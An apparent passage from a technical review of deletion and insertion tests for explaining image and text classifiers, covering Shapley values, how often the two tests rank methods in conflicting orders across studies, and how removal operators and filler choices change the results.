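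The Shapley value of feature i is the average rise in the score from adding i, taken over every possible order of adding the features. The average includes the rise from adding i to the blank input, when i comes first, and the drop from removing i from the full input, when i comes last. In the "or" model, adding a1 raises the score by 0.6 if it comes before a2 and by nothing otherwise. It comes before a2 in half the orders, so its Shapley value is 0.3.

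| Method | Scores of a1, a2, b with "or" | Resulting order | Scores of a1, a2, b with "and" | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature from the full input | 0, 0, 0.4 | b, a1, a2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | a1, a2, b |
| Add one feature to the blank input | 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 | a1, a2, b | 0, 0, 0.4 | b, a1, a2 |
| Shapley value | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | b, a1, a2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | b, a1, a2 |

Removal scores are not guaranteed to do best on deletion, nor addition scores on insertion. In the "or" model, the addition scores rank a1 and a2 first, which gives an insertion AUC of 0.55, the worst possible. In the "and" model, the removal scores also rank a1 and a2 first, which gives the worst possible deletion AUC, 0.45. Both methods choose the best first step for their own test, but they get the second step wrong because they score a2 as if a1 had not just been added or removed.

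In the four-feature model of Shanklin and colleagues, removing features 1 to 4 one at a time from the full input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so features 1 and 2 have the highest removal scores. Yet this pair does worse on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency than either of the two explanations in their reversal. Removing the pair lowers the score by 14, and keeping only the pair leaves a score of 1 out of 20.

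The order a1, b, a2 is the best on insertion with "or" and on deletion with "and", but it never appears in the table. All three methods give a1 and a2 the same score because the two features play the same role in the model, so b can only come before both or after both. An evaluator could find the missing order by choosing each feature based on those already changed. But that order would be tailored to one test, and it would rank a1 first and a2 last even though they play the same role in the model.

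Shapley values are the same in both models, so they don't distinguish "or" from "and". They put b first in each case, which is the best order on deletion with "or" and on insertion with "and". Hama and colleagues construct another example in which sorting by Shapley value doesn't maximise insertion AUC. Three features contribute 3, 2 and 1, and the interaction between the first two adds a negative contribution A between −2 and −1. With A = −1.5, the Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, but the order 1, 3, 2 has a larger insertion area than 1, 2, 3 (a sum of 11.5 against 11). The Shapley order is better on deletion, where a lower sum is better (8.5 against 9.5), so the two tests rank these orders differently.

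Hama and colleagues don't see this as a flaw in either Shapley values or insertion AUC. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over 2^(n−1) sets of other features, while an insertion curve uses its effect when added to just one of those sets. In their experiments, Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had the largest area in seven of eight comparisons over two datasets, and DeepLIFT beat it by only 0.002 in the eighth. Shapley order is a good guess on such models, though it isn't guaranteed to be optimal.

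### The scale of the output

Whether feature effects add up depends on the output scale. In logistic regression, they add up exactly on the logit scale. The probability is a curved function of the logit that flattens near 0 and 1, so the same features interact on the probability scale. Once one strong feature has raised the probability to 0.98, another can add at most 0.02, so the two look redundant.

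Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value still gives the best insertion order for any model that is an increasing function of an additive one. This includes logistic regression on both the log-odds and probability scales. IG also gives this order if the function is differentiable. The same ranking is best on deletion too, because at every step the top k features have the largest combined effect and the remaining features have the smallest. Interactions alone therefore don't rule out a ranking that is best on both tests.

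They can still make two imperfect rankings conflict. Take a two-class model whose logit is −2 for the blank input and rises by 6 with feature p, by 4 with q and by 1 with r. The best order is p, q, r. Two attribution methods that each make one mistake get these areas:

| Ranking | Insertion, logit | Deletion, logit | Insertion, probability | Deletion, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, r, q | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
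| q, p, r | 4.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

On the logit scale, the ranking q, p, r scores best on both tests. On the probability scale, with the same model and rankings, it still scores best on deletion but not on insertion. Feature p alone brings the probability to 0.98, which leaves little room to rise, so the order p, r, q loses little by adding the weak feature r before q. On the logit scale, adding r instead of q makes the output 3 units lower at that step.

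Petsiuk and colleagues record probabilities and Gevaert and colleagues record logits, so the two groups could find different conflicts on the same model with the same removal operator. Blücher and colleagues compute Shapley values from the logarithm of the probability but draw their curves with the probability itself, so different interactions affect the attributions and the test. In an image network with many classes, the probability of "goldfish" also depends on the logits of the other classes, so removing a patch can lower it by raising the "shark" logit while the "goldfish" logit stays the same. The proof for logistic regression doesn't cover this case, where even the best order can differ between logits and probabilities.

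## How often do the two orders conflict, and which methods does each favour?

On convolutional image classifiers, deletion and insertion tests have ranked between a third and 70% of method pairs in opposite orders, even when both tests used the same removal operator. The share depends on the network and the methods compared. Many of the conflicts are between a method that produces smooth, blob-like heatmaps and one that produces fine-grained heatmaps.

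### Counting the conflicts

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight attribution methods on ResNet-50 and a subset of ImageNet. Two of the eight are less common: AdaSISE, a variant of RISE that uses the network's own feature maps as masks, and TAME, which trains an attention module to draw the heatmap. Their headline insertion scores match those for a blurred fill and their headline deletion scores match those for a dataset-mean fill, so the headline pair changes two things at once. Their supplement runs both tests with each fill. With the dataset mean in both, the scores are:

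| Method | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 0.510 | 0.129 |
| RISE | 0.497 | 0.134 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.169 |
| TAME | 0.481 | 0.176 |
| LRP | 0.425 | 0.071 |
| IG | 0.230 | 0.059 |
| Occlusion | 0.207 | 0.088 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.160 | 0.101 |

AdaSISE, RISE, Grad-CAM and TAME each beat all of the other four methods on insertion and lose to all of them on deletion, which gives 16 conflicts. LRP and IG also swap places between the two tests, so 17 of the 28 pairs conflict. The same 16 conflicts appear with random noise or blur as the fill, and also when the evaluators change a 9 by 9 pixel square at each step instead of a single pixel.

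The two tests order the four methods at the top of the table the same way, except that RISE and Grad-CAM tie on insertion. AdaSISE comes first of the four and TAME last on both tests.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) compares its own method, HSIC, with ten others, using both tests with a black fill on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks. HSIC hides random sets of patches and scores each patch by the strength of the statistical dependence between the output and whether that patch was visible. The table below gives the number of conflicting pairs in each set of published averages and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings (1 if identical, −1 if reversed).

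| Source | Network | Fill in both tests | Pairs in conflict | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandersmissen and Oramas | ResNet-50 | Dataset mean | 17 of 28 | −0.56 |
| Vandersmissen and Oramas | ResNet-50 | Noise | 18 of 28 | −0.60 |
| Vandersmissen and Oramas | ResNet-50 | Blur | 20 of 28 | −0.67 |
| Novello and colleagues | ResNet50 | Black | 20 of 55 | 0.41 |
| Novello and colleagues | VGG16 | Black | 17 of 55 | 0.54 |
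| Novello and colleagues | EfficientNet | Black | 31 of 55 | −0.21 |
| Novello and colleagues | MobileNetV2 | Black | 28 of 55 | −0.08 |

Two unrelated rankings would conflict on about half of all pairs, so a method's deletion rank barely predicts its insertion rank on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. These counts treat any difference in score as a win, although some differences are smaller than the published error margins. The VGG16 row also depends on which deletion score is used for Grad-CAM++, because the paper gives 0.125 in one table and 0.105 in another. Using 0.105 would reduce the number of conflicting pairs to 14 and raise the correlation to 0.70.

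The two studies got opposite results on ResNet-50, partly because they tested different sets of methods. But even the methods they share ranked differently. Novello and colleagues found that RISE beats both IG and SmoothGrad on both tests, while Vandersmissen and Oramas found that it beats them on insertion and loses to them on deletion. The two groups used different fills and different pretrained copies of the network, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

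Duan, Li and colleagues ran a broader comparison in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024). Their benchmark, Meta-Rank, has six architectures, four datasets and 26 test cases. They removed pixels in both orders and measured the drop in the network's accuracy. They tested eight methods: saliency, input × gradient, IG, DeepLIFT, LRP, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and guided Grad-CAM.

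The Spearman correlation between the two orders' rankings did not exceed 0.8, the study's threshold for a strong correlation, in any of nine combinations of network and dataset. That threshold is demanding because, with eight methods, moving one method four places while the rest keep their relative order lowers the correlation to 0.76. Some of these cases may therefore involve only one or two unstable methods.

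Changing the order did not disrupt the rankings much more than changing the network or dataset did. When Duan and colleagues kept the order fixed, only 2 of 18 comparisons between networks and 5 of 18 between datasets gave a strong correlation. The rankings were far steadier between checkpoints of a single training run. They also mostly agreed on the worst method, deconvolution, which scored well below the other seven on the combined scale. Duan and colleagues also tried the fill that Rong and colleagues designed to make the two orders agree, but on four test cases every correlation still stayed below the threshold.

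### Correlations that compare images

Several studies report a different statistic, which is easy to misread as a count of conflicts. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett and colleagues (2020) proposed judging the reliability of these tests by whether one test gives consistent results under different settings and whether two tests agree on what a good explanation is. They removed pixels in both orders over 100 steps, filling them with either the dataset mean or uniform noise. According to Gevaert and colleagues' summary, both the order and the fill greatly affected the scores, which suggested that tests meant to measure the same thing were measuring different properties.

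Vandersmissen and Oramas correlated each attribution method's insertion scores with its deletion scores across images, after flipping one scale so that higher meant better on both. The correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.72. They concluded that the two tests are based on opposing notions of a good explanation.

A negative correlation between performance on the two tests could appear even if they ranked all eight methods identically, because some images raise the area under both curves whatever the heatmap looks like. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on one photograph and 0.30 on another. The first photograph will tend to have more area under both curves, which means a better insertion score and a worse deletion score. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the true class even when the network had predicted something else, and ResNet-50 was right on only 75.6%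 of the images, so the true class's starting probability must have varied widely.

The same effect inflates the agreement between different settings of one test, because easy images score high on insertion with any fill. Correlations across fills and step sizes ranged from 0.78 to 0.95 for insertion and from 0.87 to 0.97 for deletion.

Gevaert and colleagues also correlated scores across images, and averaged the result over 14 methods. They used eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Scores from tests that differed only in order (MoRF against LeRF) were strongly negatively correlated, and they concluded that the pairs were largely redundant and that an evaluator could save time by running only one of the two. The two groups therefore interpreted a strong negative correlation differently, one as opposition and the other as redundancy.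 An evaluator can't tell from either interpretation whether the two tests would choose the same method.

In their comparison of methods, most methods beat a random heatmap on nearly every test on the two simplest datasets, MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of large photographs, Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP did better on some tests, while DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients did better on others. DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients are relatives of DeepLIFT and IG that average over several reference images. In an example on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the tests they selected but clearly lost on two deletion-type tests, one that removes whole segments and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes.

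They also measured how consistently each test ranks the methods from one image to the next. Insertion was among the least consistent tests on almost every dataset, in both orders. They inserted at most 15% of the pixels, so the image stays mostly blank, which probably makes the model's output erratic. A conflict on a single image is therefore weak evidence about the methods.

### Smooth maps and fine-grained maps

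Gevaert and colleagues suspected that the difference came from granularity. Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid of activations from a late layer, and Kernel SHAP scores whole segments, so both produce coarse maps. Gradient-based methods can give neighbouring pixels very different scores. Vandersmissen and Oramas had the same suspicion, and they tested it by blurring the heatmaps of IG and SmoothGrad while leaving everything else alone:

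| Heatmap | Insertion AUC, blurred fill | Deletion AUC, mean fill |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.500 | 0.059 |
| IG, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 |

Blurring improved insertion and worsened deletion for both methods. IG went from the best deletion score in the study to the same score as RISE. Each column uses one fill throughout, so the different fills don't affect the before-and-after comparison.

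Novello and colleagues found the same trade-off by changing the resolution of a single method. HSIC divides the image into a square grid and scores each cell, so a finer grid gives a sharper map. They ran it on MobileNetV2 with 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged over 27 runs that differed in the number and type of random masks:

| Cells per side | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.402 | 0.097 |
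| 9 | 0.354 | 0.092 |
| 10 | 0.340 | 0.090 |

As the map gets sharper, its deletion score improves and its insertion score gets worse. Going from 6 to 10 cells per side improves the deletion AUC by 0.007 and worsens the insertion AUC by 0.062. An evaluator who tuned the grid on deletion alone would choose the finest one and lose almost nine times as much on insertion as they gained on deletion.

One explanation is that the two tests start from different images. Deletion starts with the full image, and the score falls fastest if the map sharply identifies the regions that matter. Insertion starts with a blank image, and a more spread-out map adds relevant secondary information along with the main evidence. RISE maps are much more spread out than HSIC maps, which would explain why RISE has the best insertion score on all four networks (0.554 against 0.481 for HSIC on ResNet50) while HSIC does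 better on deletion.

The rest of their results only partly fit this. RISE should do badly on deletion, and the paper describes it as far behind. But on ResNet50 and VGG16 it is second only to HSIC among the black-box methods (0.114 against 0.105, and 0.106 against 0.099). It ranks much lower only on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2. Plain saliency maps are very fine-grained, yet on ResNet50 their deletion score of 0.158 is among the worst.

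The clearest exception is YOLOv4, an object detector they tested on 1,000 COCO images. They describe the RISE and Kernel SHAP maps from this test as often blurry, so by their explanation HSIC should have done better than both on deletion and worse on insertion. Instead, it had the best insertion score of the three (0.658, against 0.634 for the RISE variant and 0.646 for Kernel SHAP) and the worst deletion score (0.088, against 0.074 and 0.070).

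Meta-Rank also shows that differences in sharpness can't fully explain the conflict. All eight of its methods trace a signal back to individual pixels and so produce fine-grained maps, yet their rankings still changed with the order.

### Does redundancy explain the trade-off?

The two tests always agree on an additive model, so the shape of a map can't cause a conflict by itself. The trade-off occurs only when features interact, and Novello and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover how the interactions produce it.

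On ResNet-50, IG and SmoothGrad, which produce scattered maps, did well on deletion and badly on insertion. Redundancy is an obvious candidate explanation, but *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* gives it as a reason to expect the opposite, that scattered pixels will do badly on deletion and possibly well on insertion.

The published deletion and insertion areas indicate the kind of interaction, because their sum equals v(N) + v(∅) minus the average interaction term J. In the dataset-mean results of Vandersmissen and Oramas, the sum is 0.631 for RISE and 0.261 for SmoothGrad, so the average J is 0.37 higher for SmoothGrad. In their curves, v(N) is roughly 0.7 and v(∅) is near zero, so the average J is about 0.44 for SmoothGrad and less than 0.1 for RISE.

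Redundant features make J negative, so a large positive J points to features that need each other, like the battery and the bulb. It makes sense that single pixels would need each other in this way. A few thousand scattered pixels on a plain background don't form a recognisable fish, so the insertion curve stays low for a long time. Replacing the same pixels in the full photograph covers the whole fish with specks of filler, and the score drops sharply. A smooth map ranks neighbouring pixels close together, so the first insertion steps already show an intact head or fin.

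Redundancy may still matter for particular images, or between large regions such as two identical dogs. But for the average gap between smooth and fine-grained maps on ResNet-50, the dominant interaction has the opposite sign to redundancy.

The grid experiment shows a change in the same direction. The sum of the two areas falls from 0.499 with 6 cells per side to 0.430 with 10, so the average J rises by 0.069 as the cells shrink. Smaller cells are presumably less recognisable on a black background.

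The deletion test can reward scattered attributions as well as accurate ones. SmoothGrad has a better deletion score than RISE, but its insertion AUC minus deletion AUC is only 0.059, compared with 0.363 for RISE. Random rankings average zero on this measure. Vandersmissen and Oramas point out that replacing the highest-gradient pixels resembles an adversarial attack, in which tiny changes chosen with the gradient cause a wrong prediction. If so, some of the drop in the model's output comes from damage by the filler rather than lost evidence, and how much will depend on the removal operator.

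Coarser steps can improve both scores, without a trade-off between them. When Vandersmissen and Oramas switched from single pixels to 9 by 9 squares with the mean fill, SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.160 to 0.261 and its deletion score fell from 0.101 to 0.077. A ranking of single pixels can evidently be noisy enough to hurt both scores.

### Training one map on both scores

A method can also be trained to score well on both tests. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) do this with a separate network that draws heatmaps for a given classifier. This is difficult because a small change to the heatmap usually doesn't change the order of the pixels, and so doesn't change either score, which leaves training with no gradient to follow.

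They get round this by making the order approximate. Let a_i be the heatmap value of pixel i and p_j the value that an ideally sorted list would have at rank j. The method computes how well each pixel fits each rank:

L_ij = −(a_i − p_j)²

The procedure adds random noise to vary the order during training, then divides the result by a temperature that controls how blurred the order is. It repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until each sums to 1, which gives every pixel a share of every rank. For example, two pixels with almost equal values might each get half of rank 1 and half of rank 2.

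A pixel's shares of the first k ranks add up to a number between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that pixel the filler replaces at step k. The classifier scores these partly replaced images, and the areas under the two curves now change smoothly with the heatmap. After training, the explainer needs one pass through the network per image, plus a few optional refinement steps.

Schinagl and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier methods, particularly on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Their maps are also sharper and follow object boundaries more closely. One heatmap can evidently do well on both tests, as those from RISE and HSIC already did on ResNet50. Doing best on both is harder, because when features are redundant there may be no single ranking that is optimal for both tests. If the training objective weights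 the two areas equally, it maximises insertion AUC minus deletion AUC, so a map can improve on the objective even if one score gets worse, as long as the other improves by more.

The training ranks regions rather than individual pixels and varies the grid that defines them, partly to keep the explainer from exploiting what Schinagl and colleagues call pixel-level shortcut artifacts. For example, the explainer could get a low deletion score by selecting scattered pixels that confuse the classifier. Good results on deletion and insertion are weaker evidence for this method than for others, because it was trained to produce them.

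The conflict counts all come from convolutional networks, most of them designed in the 2010s. Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers because most attribution methods were built for convolutional networks. Schinagl and colleagues use both tests on transformers, but to train and score explainers rather than to count conflicts. The proof by Shanklin and colleagues doesn't provide conflict counts for language models.

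The pattern may be different on transformers. According to Schinagl and colleagues, existing perturbation methods usually score whole patches there and produce coarse, blocky maps. Most of the conflicts on ResNet-50 came from the contrast between smooth and scattered maps, and a comparison limited to these patch-based methods would contain little of that contrast. Adding a pixel-level method could bring it back.

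## How does the removal operator change the verdict?

Changing the removal operator can change which attribution method ranks higher, even on a linear model, where deletion and insertion always agree. In a deep network, the operator also affects whether the two tests agree, because the filler that replaces removed pixels can reveal the class, damage the image or favour a method that uses the same filler.

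### Two fills on a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. If the operator replaces feature i with a fill value b_i, the output falls by (x_i − b_i)w_i, regardless of which other features have already been replaced. The best order for both tests is therefore from the largest (x_i − b_i)w_i to the smallest.

Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the input is (4, 2), so the full score is 4 + 6 = 10. With a fill of 0, the features contribute 4 and 6, so the second should rank higher. Changing the fill to 1.5 makes the contributions 2.5 and 1.5, so the first feature should then rank higher.

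| Fill | Order | Deletion scores | Deletion AUC | Insertion scores | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 10, 6, 0 | 5.33 | 0, 4, 10 | 4.67 |
| 0 | 2, 1 | 10, 4, 0 | 4.67 | 0, 6, 10 | 5.33 |
| 1.5 | 1, 2 | 10, 7.5, 6 | 7.83 | 6, 8.5, 10 | 8.17 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1 | 10, 8.5, 6 | 8.17 | 6, 7.5, 10 | 7.83 |

Under each fill, the same feature order scores best on both deletion and insertion, but which order that is depends on the fill. The second feature contributes more than the first when the fill is 0 and less when it is 1.5. The order switches at a fill of 1, where each feature contributes 3. Both results are correct for the same model because they measure contributions relative to different fills.

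The fill can therefore decide which attribution method scores better. A method that ranks features by their gradient, which here is the weight, always ranks the second feature highest, so it wins with a fill of 0 and loses with a fill of 1.5. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) also use a linear model to compare the weight, which shows how sensitive the output is to a feature, with weight times input, which shows how much the feature contributes. They argue that a test can judge a method fairly only if the two have compatible goals.

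*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves that four attribution methods tie on linear models of any size when removed features are set to zero. Input × gradient, IG, occlusion and RISE all rank the features by x_i w_i, so they all reach the lowest possible deletion AUC and the highest possible insertion AUC.

Their second proposition states that saliency and SmoothGrad, which rank features by w_i, minimise the deletion AUC when the operator adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it. The direction appears to be wrong. The noise averages ½, so perturbing feature i raises the expected output by w_i/2, and the curve stays lowest when the features with the smallest weights are perturbed first. In the example, perturbing the first feature and then the second gives expected scores of 10, 10.5 and 12, while the opposite order gives 10, 11.5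 and 12. Ranking by descending weight is therefore the worst choice for deletion. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would tie.

Their experiments also use a different operator from the one the proposition describes. They replace pixels with noise, which on a linear model is equivalent on average to a fill of ½. Their wider conclusion, that the best ranking depends on the operator, doesn't depend on the second proposition, because the fills of 0 and 1.5 already show it.

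### Blank images and unfamiliar inputs

Picard and colleagues ranked more than a dozen attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, using 11 removal operators, including constant colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled image frequencies. The deletion ranking changed greatly from one operator to another, while the insertion ranking stayed fairly steady. On a vision transformer, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less steady than on the ResNet.

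A linear model doesn't explain this difference, because both tests depend on the fill in the same way in such a model. To look for an explanation, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the training data, using the distance between the network's internal representation of the image and that of the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images close to it.

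The shapes of the curves partly explain this. When a deletion curve drops early, most of the area under it comes from the first few steps, when the image is nearly intact. The area under an insertion curve that rises early is spread over many steps, and in a large share of them much of the image is still filler.

Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours whichever method makes the image resemble the model's training images in the fewest steps. The ranking would then stay steady under many fills, but that would not show that the top features are the ones the model uses on an ordinary photograph. Their explanation fits the ResNet-50 results of Vandersmissen and Oramas, in which smooth maps scored best on insertion with every fill, because smooth maps restore a recognisable region early.

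Picard and colleagues think deletion could be reliable if the operator removed information well, but even a small amount of filler can lower a model's score for reasons that have little to do with the missing content. Wang and Wang masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and found that a random ranking lowered VGG-16's accuracy and class score faster than Grad-CAM's ranking did. A random ranking contains no information about the model, so the scattered filler probably caused the faster drop.

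Picard and colleagues also gave the ResNet50 images made entirely of filler, and for several of the operators it assigned a high probability to some class. Insertion starts from this image and deletion ends with it, so the model's response to plain grey or noise affects both scores. Jain and colleagues, whom Picard and colleagues cite, call this problem missingness bias. They found that removal is slightly better defined for vision transformers, which take in an image as a sequence of patches, so an evaluator could leave a patch out instead of painting over it. Picard and colleagues painted over pixels when testing their transformer too, so we can't judge from its unstable rankings how well leaving patches out would work.

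Picard and colleagues also found a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image familiar. The operators that removed more information, measured by how far the model's logits fell, produced less familiar images.

### When the shape of the filler reveals the class

Filler can also leak the answer through its outline. Rong and colleagues study this in tests that retrain the classifier on the altered images and then measure its accuracy. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heatmap marks the object, so MoRF deletion covers it with grey. The retrained classifier can still learn to predict the answer from the position of the grey patch. Accuracy then stays high, and the good heatmap scores badly.

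Their analysis uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that records which pixels are missing, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is all the information about the class in the filled image, which limits the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. The first term on the right, which the evaluator wants to measure, is the class information in the filled image once the mask is known. The second term is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add once the filled image is known. If the filler is plain grey, the mask is visible in the image and adds nothing, so the third term is zero and the second counts in full. If the filler hides the mask, the third term cancels most of the second.

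A leak raises accuracy whichever end of the ranking the evaluator removes, so it worsens a heatmap's score on MoRF deletion, where low accuracy is good, and improves it on LeRF deletion, where high accuracy is good. In an extreme case, the evaluator could follow a heatmap's ranking and remove pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained classifier would then get the best possible accuracy on LeRF deletion, even though the heatmap explains nothing.

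Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a classifier on the masks alone. With masks from IG-SG, which averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the image, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full images. A second small network could identify the filler pixels almost without error when the fill was a fixed colour.

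Noisy linear imputation is designed to hide the mask. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves for their values together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the averaging.

They compared the fills on IG, IG-SG and two relatives, IG-SQ and IG-Var, which take the average square and the variance over the noisy copies. With retraining on CIFAR-10, the rankings were:

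| Place | Fixed fill, MoRF deletion | Fixed fill, LeRF deletion | Noisy linear, MoRF deletion | Noisy linear, LeRF deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IG | IG-SG | IG-SG | IG-SG |
| 2 | IG-Var | IG | IG | IG |
| 3 | IG-SQ | IG-SQ | IG-SQ | IG-SQ |
| 4 | IG-SG | IG-Var | IG-Var | IG-Var |

With the fixed fill, IG-SG ranks last on MoRF deletion and first on LeRF deletion. With noisy linear imputation, it ranks first on both, and the two tests rank the methods in the same order. Almost all of the change for IG-SG is on MoRF deletion. With half of the pixels removed, switching to noisy linear imputation lowers accuracy on that test from 75.0% to 67.5%, while accuracy on LeRF deletion stays at 81.3%.

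The result is less clear across eight methods, the four above and four based on guided backpropagation. Rong and colleagues also tested a GAN, a generative network that fills in plausible content, and repeated all the tests on Food-101, a set of larger photographs of food. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings.

| Dataset | Classifier | Fixed fill | Noisy linear | GAN |
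|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Food-101 | Retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Food-101 | Original | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |

The leak can't explain all of these numbers. It only affects a classifier that has learned what the mask shapes mean, and the original classifier had no opportunity to learn this. But on CIFAR-10 the new fill improved agreement about as much without retraining as with it, perhaps because it distorts the images less. The GAN hid the mask best of the three on CIFAR-10, so its column should have the highest values there if a visible mask were the main cause of the conflict. Its values are not the highest, but that may be because the GAN also added patterns absent from the original images and produced artefacts when many pixels were missing.

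Rong and colleagues recommend noisy linear imputation without retraining, a procedure they call ROAD (remove and debias). It took 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 seconds for retraining with a fixed fill. However, agreement on Food-101 got worse in this setting. They attribute that to noise, since the curves lie close together and small differences change the ranking. Duan and colleagues later found no strong agreement with noisy linear imputation either. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

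### Methods that use the same operator as the test

Many attribution methods remove features themselves, so they also need a removal operator. A method has an advantage when its operator matches the test's. For example, on a linear model with weights w_i, integrated gradients (IG) with reference values b_i gives feature i a score of exactly (x_i − b_i)w_i. Ranking features by these scores gives the best possible ranking if the test also replaces removed features with b_i.

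In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found this advantage in text when they examined Input Marginalization, which Kim and colleagues had proposed a year earlier. The method hides one word and uses BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words, to produce likely replacements. It then averages the classifier's output over these replacements, weighted by BERT's probabilities. The word's attribution is the resulting drop in the classifier's log-odds.

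Pham and colleagues compared Input Marginalization with three simpler methods that also remove one word at a time, by deleting it, replacing it with a padding token or replacing it with the token for unknown words. They ran two versions of the deletion test on SST-2, which contains film reviews, and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each version changes up to 20% of the words. The first deletes them, and the second replaces them with BERT's top guess. A lower AUC is better.

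| Dataset | Operator in the test | Input Marginalization | Deleted word | Padding token | Unknown-word token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Delete words | 0.473 | 0.424 | 0.437 | 0.446 |
| SST-2 | Replace with BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 | 0.497 | 0.505 |
| e-SNLI | Delete words | 0.391 | 0.251 | 0.280 | 0.374 |
| e-SNLI | Replace with BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 | 0.324 | 0.364 |

Input Marginalization comes last whenever the test deletes words and first whenever it uses BERT to replace them. The method that deletes words comes first in both deletion rows. The ranking also reversed on SST-2 when RoBERTa, a related language model, replaced BERT. Kim and colleagues had reported only the BERT version of the test, on SST-2.

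An example from Pham and colleagues shows how the advantage arises. In a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", BERT predicts the hidden word "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The average replacement is therefore almost identical to the original sentence, and the word gets an attribution near zero. A BERT-based deletion test also restores "hot" and records no change, so it can't reveal that the classifier relied on the word. The attribution stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights, which suggests that it reflects BERT more than the classifier.

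Zero is nearly right if an evaluator wants to know how the output would change if another plausible word replaced this one, but wrong if the question is whether the classifier uses the word. Agreement between the two orders wouldn't settle the matter, because a method that shares the test's operator can rank first in both. Pham and colleagues say that the bias extends in principle to insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

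They also compared Input Marginalization with plain word deletion in tests that retrain the classifier. One of six comparisons showed a significant difference, and it favoured plain deletion. BERT's replacements helped LIME more, giving it slightly but consistently better results in the retraining tests. LIME hides about half the words at once, which lowered the classifier's accuracy by 16 to 26 percentage points on three datasets, compared with 1 to 5 points for deleting one word. Realistic filler therefore seems to matter more when much of the input is missing, as it is at the start of an insertion curve.

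### More realistic filler for images

Inpainting fills removed parts of an image with plausible content, as BERT does for text, and it can likewise restore the evidence that was removed. Picard and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known case of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct heatmap marks the snow. When the evaluator removes the snow, the inpainting model paints it back in, because the rest of the image shows a dog outdoors in winter. The classifier's score doesn't fall, so the test penalises the correct heatmap. Removing the dog makes this worse, because the inpainting model may fill the gap with more snow.

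In another of their examples, one attribution method selected random pixels and another selected a more structured region. The inpainting model reconstructed nearly the same picture from both masks, so both methods got the same deletion score. A strong enough inpainting model could therefore make the two orders agree by hiding the differences between heatmaps.

Picard and colleagues conclude that the filler shouldn't depend on the image, which rules out inpainting and local averages. Noisy linear imputation is a local average, although their criticism applies less to it when the missing region is large, because it can spread nearby colours but can't generate snow.

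### A separate blank image for each model

Their own proposal is to compute a blank image for each network. They look for an image that produces zero activations in the layer just before the output, so that only the constant terms of the last layer affect the logits. To keep the image natural-looking, they fix the strength r of each spatial frequency at the average for the dataset and adjust only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall:

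φ* = the φ that minimises ‖f_ℓ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

Here F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image, and f_ℓ is the network up to that layer. The blank images for nine networks looked very different, which supports the idea that what counts as blank depends on the model.

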